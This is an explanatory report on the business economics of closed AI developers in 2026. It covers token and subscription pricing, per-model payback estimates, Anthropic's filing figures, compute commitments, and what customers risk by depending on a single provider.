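# How closed AI developers earn from future models, and what customers risk by depending on them

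## What closed AI developers sell and how they are paid

Closed AI developers are companies that train AI models, keep them private and sell access to them. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their customers range from individuals who pay $20 a month for an assistant to companies that build the models into their own products and spend millions of dollars a year.

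A developer spends heavily on a model before it can sell access to it, and often replaces the model within months. In early October 2026, the most capable Claude model on general sale was Fable 5.1. By late November it was Fable 5.2, which cost a fifth less. Because the developer has little time to recover the cost of any one model, it needs customers who stay from one model to the next and spend more as the models improve. Those customers build products and working habits around models that the developer can change, reprice or withdraw.

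### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the output is good. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. The developer pays for training however much it sells, while the cost of inference grows with every request.

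The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or a cloud company that resells it. Anyone can download, run and adapt the weights of an open-weight model, within the terms of its licence. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor-research firm, reports that American hosting companies such as Fireworks now run Kimi K3 for their own customers, and that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi. Fireworks customers can therefore move to another host and keep using the same model. Anthropic's customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead, but Anthropic still decides what goes into Claude and how long each version stays available.

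### Three ways of charging

Under consumption pricing, customers pay for the amount they use, measured in tokens. A token is a small piece of text, about four characters or three-quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Companies usually pay this way when they connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Their bills have no built-in limit. Lauricella, in *How Anthropic makes money*, describes corporations whose spending went from almost nothing to $10 million because the total depended on what individual programmers chose to do.

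Subscriptions charge a flat fee and limit usage. Claude's Pro plan costs $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025). Max has five times Pro's weekly allowance, and Ultra has ten times. Access to Anthropic's best models also depends on the plan. Pro includes the Opus models, but Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on it. A better model can therefore lead someone to move to a more expensive plan even if prices stay the same.

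Business contracts charge for both seats and usage. A seat lets one named employee use the product. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and the customer pays for all tokens at ordinary API rates. Sacra gives a starting price of $20 per seat per month, with a minimum of 20 seats, so a firm that bought seats for 200 staff would pay $48,000 a year before usage charges. Administrators can limit spending for the whole organisation or for one person, but customers who buy through self-service cannot give up seats during the year.

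Anthropic's older Enterprise contracts included a usage allowance in the seat fee. Anthropic is moving those customers to the new terms when they next renew. OpenAI has made a similar change for some of its large customers, replacing per-message charges with the token rates in its *ChatGPT Rate Card*. It still sells smaller firms seats with usage included. According to its *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*, a premium seat costs $100 a month on an annual contract and includes five times the usage of a standard seat.

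The largest buyers negotiate prices. Anthropic offers them tiered incentives for minimum commitments, contracts in which the customer promises to spend at least a fixed sum, usually for a discount. These customers therefore pay at most the list price.

### One request, from prompt to bill

Suppose a large property management company has connected its document software to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. An employee asks which clauses in a new lease don't follow company policy.

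The software assembles a prompt that includes the company's 15,000-word policy handbook (about 20,000 tokens) and the 22,500-word lease (30,000 tokens). The model runs two web searches to check for changes in local rent law, which return another 10,000 tokens of text. It then generates 6,000 tokens of output. About 2,000 are the answer the employee reads, and the rest are reasoning the model writes beforehand, which the customer also pays for.

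The handbook is the same in every request, so OpenAI can keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge a twentieth of the normal rate to reuse it. The customer pays separately to store the copy, about 20 cents per half hour in this example. Each kind of token is charged at its own rate per million tokens. At the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the request costs 59 cents on Astra and 16 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family.

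| Part of the request | Amount | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, from the cache | 20,000 tokens | $0.008 | $0.002 |
| Lease, new input | 30,000 tokens | $0.240 | $0.060 |
| Web searches | 2 calls | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| Text from the searches | 10,000 tokens | $0.080 | $0.020 |
| Output | 6,000 tokens | $0.240 | $0.060 |
| Total | | $0.588 | $0.162 |

The 6,000 tokens of output cost as much as the 30,000 tokens of the lease because OpenAI charges five times as much per token for output as for input. OpenAI takes 40% off its token rates for eligible background requests that it may finish at any time within eight hours. If the employee can wait that long, the Astra total would fall to about 36 cents.

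At 1,000 documents a day over 250 working days, the company would pay about $147,000 a year for Astra or $40,500 for Sol. Whether the better model is worth the extra $106,500 depends on what a missed clause costs.

Spending rises faster when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent may call the model dozens of times to read files, make changes and check its work. Anthropic also charges 8 cents for each hour an agent runs on its servers. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents. Sacra points out that a customer's spending can grow with the number and length of these tasks while its number of employees stays the same.

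### Terms for income and dependence

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A developer that takes in $100 and spends $56 on running its models for customers has a gross margin of 44%. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44% in his interview with Lauricella, before the company had published its accounts. Microsoft's gross margin is near 70%.

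The compute ratio is revenue divided by all spending on computing, both for research and for serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $9.86 billion, a ratio of 1.72. Gross margin can't be calculated from this ratio because the expense combines the cost of developing the next models with the cost of running current ones.

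Net revenue retention is what a group of customers pays now as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier. If last year's customers paid $1 million then and pay $1.2 million now, it is 120%, regardless of how many new customers have joined. Anthropic's is about 900%, according to Sacra, which draws on the company's filing for a share offering. A figure that high reflects low spending a year ago as much as high spending now, and is a poor guide to later years.

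Switching cost is the money, time and risk a customer bears in moving to another provider. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave. Suppose the property manager would have to spend $50,000 to rewrite its prompts and test a new model on old leases. If a rival offered equal quality for a fifth less, the company would save $29,400 a year and recover the $50,000 in about 20 months. If it expected the comparison between providers to change within a year, it would stay and keep paying the higher price. Forrester, a firm that advises corporate technology buyers, tells Anthropic's customers to resist long-term contracts for this reason in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

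Multi-homing is the use of several providers at once. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a given task best.

A vendor roadmap is a provider's plan for future models, prices, retirements and access rules, none of which the customer controls. OpenAI, for example, has closed fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, to new users. Customers who already have fine-tuned models can run them only until OpenAI withdraws the older models they are based on, which is called model retirement.

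### The main developers in late 2026

OpenAI has the largest direct audience. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each week as of August 2026, according to Sacra. To earn money from users who pay little or nothing, the company planned to show advertisements in the free version and the low-priced Go plan, but not in its more expensive plans, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude entirely free of advertising.

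OpenAI fits its usual description as a consumer business less and less. Its revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its sales to businesses doubled from the quarter before, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), though the company still made a large operating loss. Business customers supplied more than half of that revenue, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference covered in Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

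Anthropic earns mainly by charging for usage, and mainly from businesses. Usage-based pricing brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21%. About 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year accounted for 74% of that year's revenue, and the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Very little of this income is under contract, and Rolfes called it "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, customers had committed to pay $13.8 billion in future, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

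Both companies' headline revenue figures need care because they are usually annualized, meaning that they project recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). When a business is growing fast, this method gives a higher figure than its accounts do. Sacra estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, when four times its third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. Definitions also differ between companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports, according to Mills (2026). Blake attributes part of the revision to accounting treatment.

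Google, by contrast, had large businesses before it had Gemini. It can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, Chrome browser and Android phones, and it runs the models on chips it designs, so it does not need Gemini's fees to cover Gemini's costs. Google also earns money from Anthropic, a competitor in which it has invested. It resells Claude through its cloud service and is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing, under a hosting commitment of at least $121 billion, so a business that switches from Gemini to Claude may still be paying Google.

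### What the evidence has to settle

A developer recovers the cost of developing a model if (*p* − *c*) × *Q* is at least *F*, where *p* is the average price it gets for a million tokens, *c* is the cost of serving them, *Q* is the number of millions of tokens it sells before replacing the model, and *F* is the development cost. The same formula covers subscriptions if their fees are spread over the tokens that subscribers use.

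A better model can raise *Q* among existing customers, because they hand over work that earlier models did badly, and their total spending can rise even while *p* falls. Net revenue retention is the nearest public measure of this spending. But it also rises when a customer extends an old model to more departments, so the useful evidence links a change in spending to a particular release.

It is hard to tell whether the extra income covers the cost of making the models, because developers report their spending for the whole company and not for each model. Compute ratios and outside estimates of gross margin have to stand in for *c* and *F*. A company that is already paying for its next model can also look unprofitable while its current one earns well.

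Some customers stay with a developer because its models are the best, and others stay because leaving is too much trouble. Both groups bring in the same revenue until a rival releases something better or cheaper. The number of customers who then leave, and the price gap the rest accept, indicate how much of the developer's income depends on lock-in. The same evidence bears on what customers risk, since a company that can change provider in a week has much less to fear from a price rise or a retired model than one that needs a year.

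## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

Developers seldom publish what a token costs them to serve, but outsiders can often estimate a company's monthly revenue and gross margin. In those terms, the condition for a model to pay for itself is:

monthly revenue × gross margin × months in service ≥ development cost

A model that brings in $500 million a month at a gross margin of 40% earns $200 million a month towards its development cost. If that cost was $1.6 billion, recovering it takes eight months. The developer can shorten this period by selling more or by making inference cheaper. It has less control over how long the model stays in service, because a rival's release can force it to bring out a replacement early.

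### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that every model can earn back its cost while the company that makes them loses more money each year. In his simplified example, a developer trains a model in one year and sells it in the next. Each model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice what it cost.

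| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The 2023 model made a profit of $100 million over its life, and the 2024 model made $1 billion. The company still lost $8.9 billion in three years because each year it was training a model that cost ten times as much as the one it was selling. If the 2026 model cost $10 billion, the same as the 2025 model, the company would take in $20 billion that year and make a $10 billion profit. If every model brings in twice its cost, the company makes money in any year when the new model costs less than twice as much as the previous one.

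Amodei acknowledged that the example leaves out the cost of inference. With revenue of twice the training cost, a model pays for itself only if its gross margin is at least 50%. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was about 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending. At that margin, $200 million of revenue leaves $80 million in gross profit, so a model that cost $100 million to train loses $20 million.

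In early 2026, Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a new version that included the cost of inference. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. The gross margin in this version is 75%.

Both sets of numbers are invented. An essay on the first set, *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss statements), questions whether real customers would behave as the example requires. For each model to return twice its cost while costs rise tenfold, revenue must rise tenfold too. The essay adds that if an open-weight model matches a $10 billion closed model within six months, the closed developer may never get its full year of sales at a high price.

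Amodei expects growth in training costs to end in one of two ways. Models may reach the largest size anyone can build, which would leave the developer with a very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, in which case the developer takes a single large loss on a model that was not worth its cost and returns to its earlier scale.

### GPT-5's four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI test the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. They take OpenAI's revenue and costs from press reports and company statements. The figures below include a March 2026 revision that raised the estimate of inference costs. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

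OpenAI does not publish revenue for each model, so the researchers counted everything the company sold between 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and 11 December, when it released GPT-5.2. The total includes ChatGPT subscriptions and sales of older models such as GPT-4o. The researchers counted GPT-5.1 as part of GPT-5 but treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because its training data was more recent and OpenAI had apparently built it on a new architecture.

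OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily between those points, it averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion for the period. To estimate the cost of inference, the researchers started with a reported gross margin of 33% on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models that year. GPT-5's share of that spending, allocated in proportion to revenue, was about $4 billion.

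That leaves a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30%, though the researchers' range is 25% to 45%. Non-research staff cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office expenses $0.2 billion. After those costs OpenAI roughly broke even, with nothing left to pay for research. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement.

The researchers estimated GPT-5's development cost as what OpenAI spent on research in the four months between releasing o3, its previous leading model, in April and releasing GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, so four months came to about $5 billion. GPT-5 earned back $2 billion of that before OpenAI replaced it.

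At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months in service to earn $5 billion. With the same revenue, it would have needed about seven and a half months at the top of the researchers' margin range and 13 at the bottom. Had sales kept growing at their 2025 pace, it would have needed about nine months at the central margin. All of these are much longer than the four months it had. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the early replacement to competition, since GPT-5 had arguably fallen behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro within three months of its release.

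### Research that serves several models

Not all of the $5 billion went into GPT-5, because some of what OpenAI learned in those months, including from failed experiments, will have gone into GPT-5.2 and later models. Sevilla and colleagues raise this objection and call their calculation illustrative. By their figures, GPT-5 earned back its cost in gross profit if its share of the $5 billion was 40% or less.

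But GPT-5 also drew on earlier research. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and it counts as GPT-5 revenue subscriptions that people had taken out to use GPT-4o.

If research spending stayed level from year to year, each model would pass on about as much cost to its successors as it inherited, and sharing research costs across models would make no difference. When spending is rising, a model passes on more than it inherits, so sharing makes the current model look better and leaves more for later models to earn back. A safer test is whether the gross profit from all of a company's models covers all of its research spending over a year or more.

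### When half the computing pays for the other half

Suppose a developer spends the same amount on computing every year, half on running models for customers (inference) and half on research. At a gross margin of 50%, each dollar spent on inference brings in two dollars of revenue, enough to pay for that dollar and a dollar of research.

Inference revenue covers a developer's whole computing budget when research's share of that budget is no greater than the gross margin on inference. If research takes a share *r* of a budget *C*, inference costs (1 − *r*) × *C*. At a gross margin of *m*, inference brings in (1 − *r*) × *C* ÷ (1 − *m*), which is at least *C* when *r* is no greater than *m*. Salaries, sales and other costs have to come out of whatever revenue is left.

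Amodei gave Patel an example of a company that spends $100 billion on computing, split equally between training and inference. The $50 billion spent on inference supports $150 billion of revenue, a margin of 67% before training costs, and the company keeps $50 billion after paying for all its computing.

Rapid growth upsets the balance between revenue and spending. For example, a developer might spend $5 billion on inference and $5 billion on research, and have revenue of $10 billion. It expects its business to triple next year, so it triples its research now to have a model ready for those customers. This year it spends $20 billion on computing and still takes in $10 billion. If the customers arrive, next year's revenue of $30 billion covers $15 billion of inference and the same $15 billion of research, and the company breaks even again. If it triples its research again, it makes a larger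 loss. Investors have to cover the losses for as long as this continues.

Patel doubted that developers would settle on using half of their computing for research. If better models are as valuable as Amodei believes, a developer should spend more than half on research and keep making losses. Amodei answered that the returns diminish. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget multiplies research spending by only 1.4, which produces a slightly better model, and the extra $20 billion may be worth more if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

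Patel also pointed out that the gross margin depends on the research. A developer that stopped training new models would make money for a couple of months, then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. This weakens any claim that today's models are profitable in themselves. Amodei agreed that training is part of the business. In the steady state he describes, developers keep training new models indefinitely at roughly the same cost each time, and he expects only three or four companies to be able to afford it.

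Developers reserve computing capacity a year or two before they know how much customers will buy. According to Amodei, a developer that reserves too little makes a profit but has to limit its research, while one that reserves too much makes a loss but has spare capacity for research. He concluded that profit in this industry depends largely on how well a company predicts demand.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

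Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic met the condition in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI used about 40% of its computing for inference, which leaves 60% for research, compared with a gross margin of 33%. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so research made up 60% of its computing, compared with a gross margin of 40%.

| | Share of computing not spent on inference for customers | Gross margin | Did revenue cover all computing? |
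|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 60% | 33% | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | 40% | No |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 73% | 85% | Yes |

Anthropic passed in 2026 without cutting back on research, which took a larger share of computing than before. Its gross margin rose much faster.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment-research newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor. At a 33% margin, OpenAI's gross profit was about $4.3 billion, or about 29% of the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate it spent on research. That looks slightly worse than GPT-5's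 four months, when gross profit was 40% of the research spending that preceded them.

The 33% gross margin includes the cost of serving free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference. If OpenAI had counted only the roughly $4.5 billion it spent on serving paying customers in 2025, its gross margin would have been 66%. The lower figure is the right one for the payback condition, because OpenAI has to serve free users to keep the audience from which subscribers come, even if advertising revenue later covers the cost of serving some of them. But two developers with the same costs can report very different margins if they account for free users differently.

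OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was over three-quarters of its total for 2025, but it made an operating loss that quarter because its gross profit did not cover research and other costs. It therefore still needs money from investors, who appear to have become a little more cautious. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese business report, cites market sources who say OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

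### Anthropic's margin and its compute ratio

The table below draws on Anthropic's filings for its share offering. The first-quarter computing cost and operating result are the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute ratio | Operating result |
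|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $1.50 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Six months later it was spending 48 cents.

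Anthropic's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue was $16.29 billion, so the gross margin was 85%, nearly double PitchBook's earlier estimate of 44%. Palazzolo also reports an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Cost of revenue had grown by 135% in a year while revenue grew fourteenfold, which implies that the gross margin a year earlier was only about 12%.

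The compute ratio counts the cost of research as well as the cost of serving customers. If it counted only the cost of serving customers, a margin of 85% would give a ratio of 6.67. For every $100 of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent about $55 on computing, of which about $15 went to serving customers and the other $40 mainly to developing models. The ratio was therefore 1.82 for the half-year. It reached 2.08 in the second quarter alone, when revenue had grown faster than computing costs.

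Kahn reports that Anthropic spent a further $9.7 billion in the half-year on computing and infrastructure for research, but Anthropic's total computing bill was only $8.95 billion. About $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers, which leaves roughly $6.5 billion for everything else. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay and shares. This reading is consistent with the rest of the accounts, because subtracting the cost of revenue and $9.7 billion from Anthropic's operating costs of $16.98 billion leaves $4.9 billion, a reasonable amount for sales, administration and other expenses.

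Anthropic's models can be put to the test that GPT-5 failed. Their gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.9 billion. That is more than the roughly $7.4 billion Anthropic spent on computing for customers and research in all of 2025, and more than its $9.7 billion research expense in the first half of 2026. On these accounts, the models on sale were paying for the research behind them and for their successors.

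The result depends on the 85% margin, which is too high for this calculation if Anthropic leaves inference for free users out of its cost of revenue. The compute ratio partly guards against this error because it includes all computing, however the company classifies it. A ratio above 1 means revenue covered the computing for customers, free users and research.

Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of whether its models earn back their cost. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can turn into shares. That charge grew as Anthropic's value rose, and it used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion on hand. OpenAI's net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025 likewise includes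 about $40 billion of charges outside its operating loss.

### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, but it went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. In its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blames two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

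Without the donations, which have nothing to do with the economics of models, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its own adjusted margin, which leaves out both donations and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This margin is generous because pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, but it is useful for comparing one quarter with the next.

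Lower prices had a smaller effect. Anthropic estimated that lower-priced new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the compute ratio from 1.72 to 1.78, recovering about a sixth of the fall from 2.08. Short-term contracts would have to cost about 40% more than long-term ones to explain the rest. That is possible, but Anthropic may also have done more research.

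The quarter does not quite fit Amodei's account of prediction errors. By his reasoning, a developer that has reserved too little computing should make a profit and do less research. Anthropic needed more than it had reserved and paid extra for it at short notice, so its margin fell as sales grew. It expects to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, as that becomes available.

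### $895 billion of computing

To secure that cheaper capacity, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion in total is due before 2031, according to Sacra. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's contracts differ greatly in how firmly they bind the company. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky from the operator TeraWulf. Tully examined seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. About $213.8 billion of the overall total carries termination rights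 or depends on conditions such as a supplier raising finance or obtaining permits, according to Yicai.

Anthropic may replace its leading model dozens of times during a 20-year data center lease, but the same building can serve each new one, so replacing a model does not waste the computers. The risk to Anthropic is that customers will buy too little overall, whichever models it is selling at the time.

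In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and had an adjusted margin of 15%, so its other costs took about 27%. If those costs keep the same share, computing can take up to 73% of revenue before the adjusted profit disappears. By this rough calculation, Anthropic would need about $95 billion of revenue over the next 12 months to pay $69.8 billion for computing without an adjusted loss. That is 40% more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Its commitments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, which would require nearly $160 billion of annual revenue.

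The calculation is imprecise because some of the money will buy equipment whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years, and because the company will probably need more computing than it has already committed to. Still, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover this spending.

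Anthropic could cover its losses for roughly three years if revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and it met every commitment. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before any money from its share offering. Under those assumptions, its adjusted losses would be about $20 billion in the first year and $67 billion in each year after that.

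Amodei described this danger to Patel before Anthropic signed many of these contracts. He said a developer that bought $1 trillion of computing a year, assuming its revenue would keep growing tenfold, would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion. Anthropic has committed to much less than that in any one year. But its contracts with suppliers run for up to two decades, while most of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice.

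## How better models raise spending by existing customers

To pay for this computing, Anthropic has to give its customers reasons to spend more. Customers may pay a higher price for a better model, give it more work or move to a more expensive subscription. Some will keep a subscription they would otherwise have cancelled.

### A dearer model above the old range

In 2025 Opus was the top of Anthropic's range, above the cheaper Sonnet. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also selling Fable, at a higher price than Opus. The table shows list prices per million tokens and the cost of an hour of coding with each model, based on Anthropic's own example of 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and excluding the fee for running the agent. The October 2026 prices come from Sacra.

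| Model | On sale | Input | Output | Hour of coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 | $75 | $1.88 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3 | $15 | $0.38 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 | $0.63 |
| Opus 5 | August 2026 | $5 | $25 | $0.63 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | October 2026 | $2 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | $10 | $50 | $1.25 |
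| Fable 5.2 | Late November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |

The price of an Opus model fell by 73% in 14 months. But for a customer who always bought Anthropic's best model, the price of an hour of coding fell from $1.88 to $0.63, then doubled to $1.25 with Fable. Fable's higher price recovered part of what Anthropic gave up by cutting the price of Opus, though Fable still costs less than Opus did in 2025. Fable 5.2 has the same token rates as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that competition limits what a developer can charge for its best model.

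Employers also limit this source of income. Many companies do not let their staff use the most advanced models, and some roles can use only Sonnet, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. An hour of coding has become a third cheaper for those staff since 2025.

### More work for the model

Anthropic states in its filing that each new Claude release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45% (quoted in Armstrong, 2026, *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*). Customers therefore have to run 33% to 82% more tasks to spend as much as before.

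Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its revenue grew by 48% in that quarter and by 132% in the next. Armstrong sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something as it becomes cheaper that their total spending rises. Opus 4.5 was better as well as cheaper, so the figures do not separate the effect of quality from the effect of price. They also include revenue from new customers Anthropic was winning at the time.

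Programmers have given the models much of this extra work. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for a Claude Enterprise user who does not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They pay about $1,500 a month for a user in the heaviest-spending 5%, who do use it.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, doubts that other professions will follow software development. When software becomes cheaper to make, companies may make more of it, but processing insurance claims or contracts faster may only reduce the work. The property manager that checks 1,000 documents a day will not receive more leases because the model has improved. It will spend more only if it finds new jobs for the model or pays for a better one.

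Agents could remove another limit by working when employees do not. Business spending data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, show little sign of this yet. Sundays accounted for 9.8% of weekly token use in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as their share of card transactions (Kharazian, 2026, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*). Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. The Sunday share may also have fallen partly because more office workers took up AI, which would add to weekday use even if agents ran as much as before at weekends.

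### Subscribers who upgrade or stay

The price steps between subscription plans are large. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. If a new model leads five of them to take the $100 plan, the group's total monthly payments rise from $2,000 to $2,400, or 20%. Anthropic's Team plan for small companies has a similar step, from $20 to $100 a seat each month when billed annually. The developer gains less than the extra fee, because the more expensive plans also allow more usage.

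In February 2026, 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products still went to personal plans, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. Labs subsidise those plans heavily, so OpenAI would gain by moving these users to business contracts even if their usage stayed the same.

Upgrades can also make money without raising anyone's bill. Subscribers get many new models at no extra charge, which gives them a reason to stay. A person who pays $20 a month for two years brings in $480, compared with $240 for someone who cancels after one year.

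Customers take up new models fast. Models released in the six months to the end of September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Armstrong compares the business to a film studio, which is only as good as its next film. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis attributes some of the slower switching to large companies that buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud and have to approve each model internally. But the 80% figure is high partly because Anthropic replaces its models so often, and it does not show how many customers would have left without the new ones.

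### What 900% retention measures

Armstrong attributes Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% to the run of better models since Opus 4.5. The median for listed software companies is 110%, and the highest any has reported is 189%, by the data company Snowflake in 2019. PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's at 140% to 170% in June.

Anthropic compares spending in one quarter with spending in the same quarter a year earlier. It counts only "qualified customers" and excludes Pro and Max subscribers, so people who move from a $20 plan to a $100 one don't affect the result.

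Suppose one qualified customer is a software company. In the third quarter of 2025, ten of its programmers tried Claude Code and each used $1,000 of tokens. A year later, 40 programmers each use $1,500 of tokens, and the finance department spends $30,000 on Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work that did not exist a year earlier. The company's quarterly bill has risen from $10,000 to $90,000, a retention of 900%.

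| Source of the extra $80,000 | Amount |
|---|---|
| 30 more programmers, each using as much as the first ten did | $30,000 |
| Heavier use by all 40 programmers | $20,000 |
| Cowork | $30,000 |

Better models probably explain much of the heavier use. They may also be why the company extended Claude Code to 40 people, and Cowork might not have been worth buying if it ran on a 2025 model. But the company may have planned from the start to give all its programmers Claude Code if the trial went well. Either way, its retention would be 900%. If it had started at $50,000 and added the same $80,000, its retention would have been 260%.

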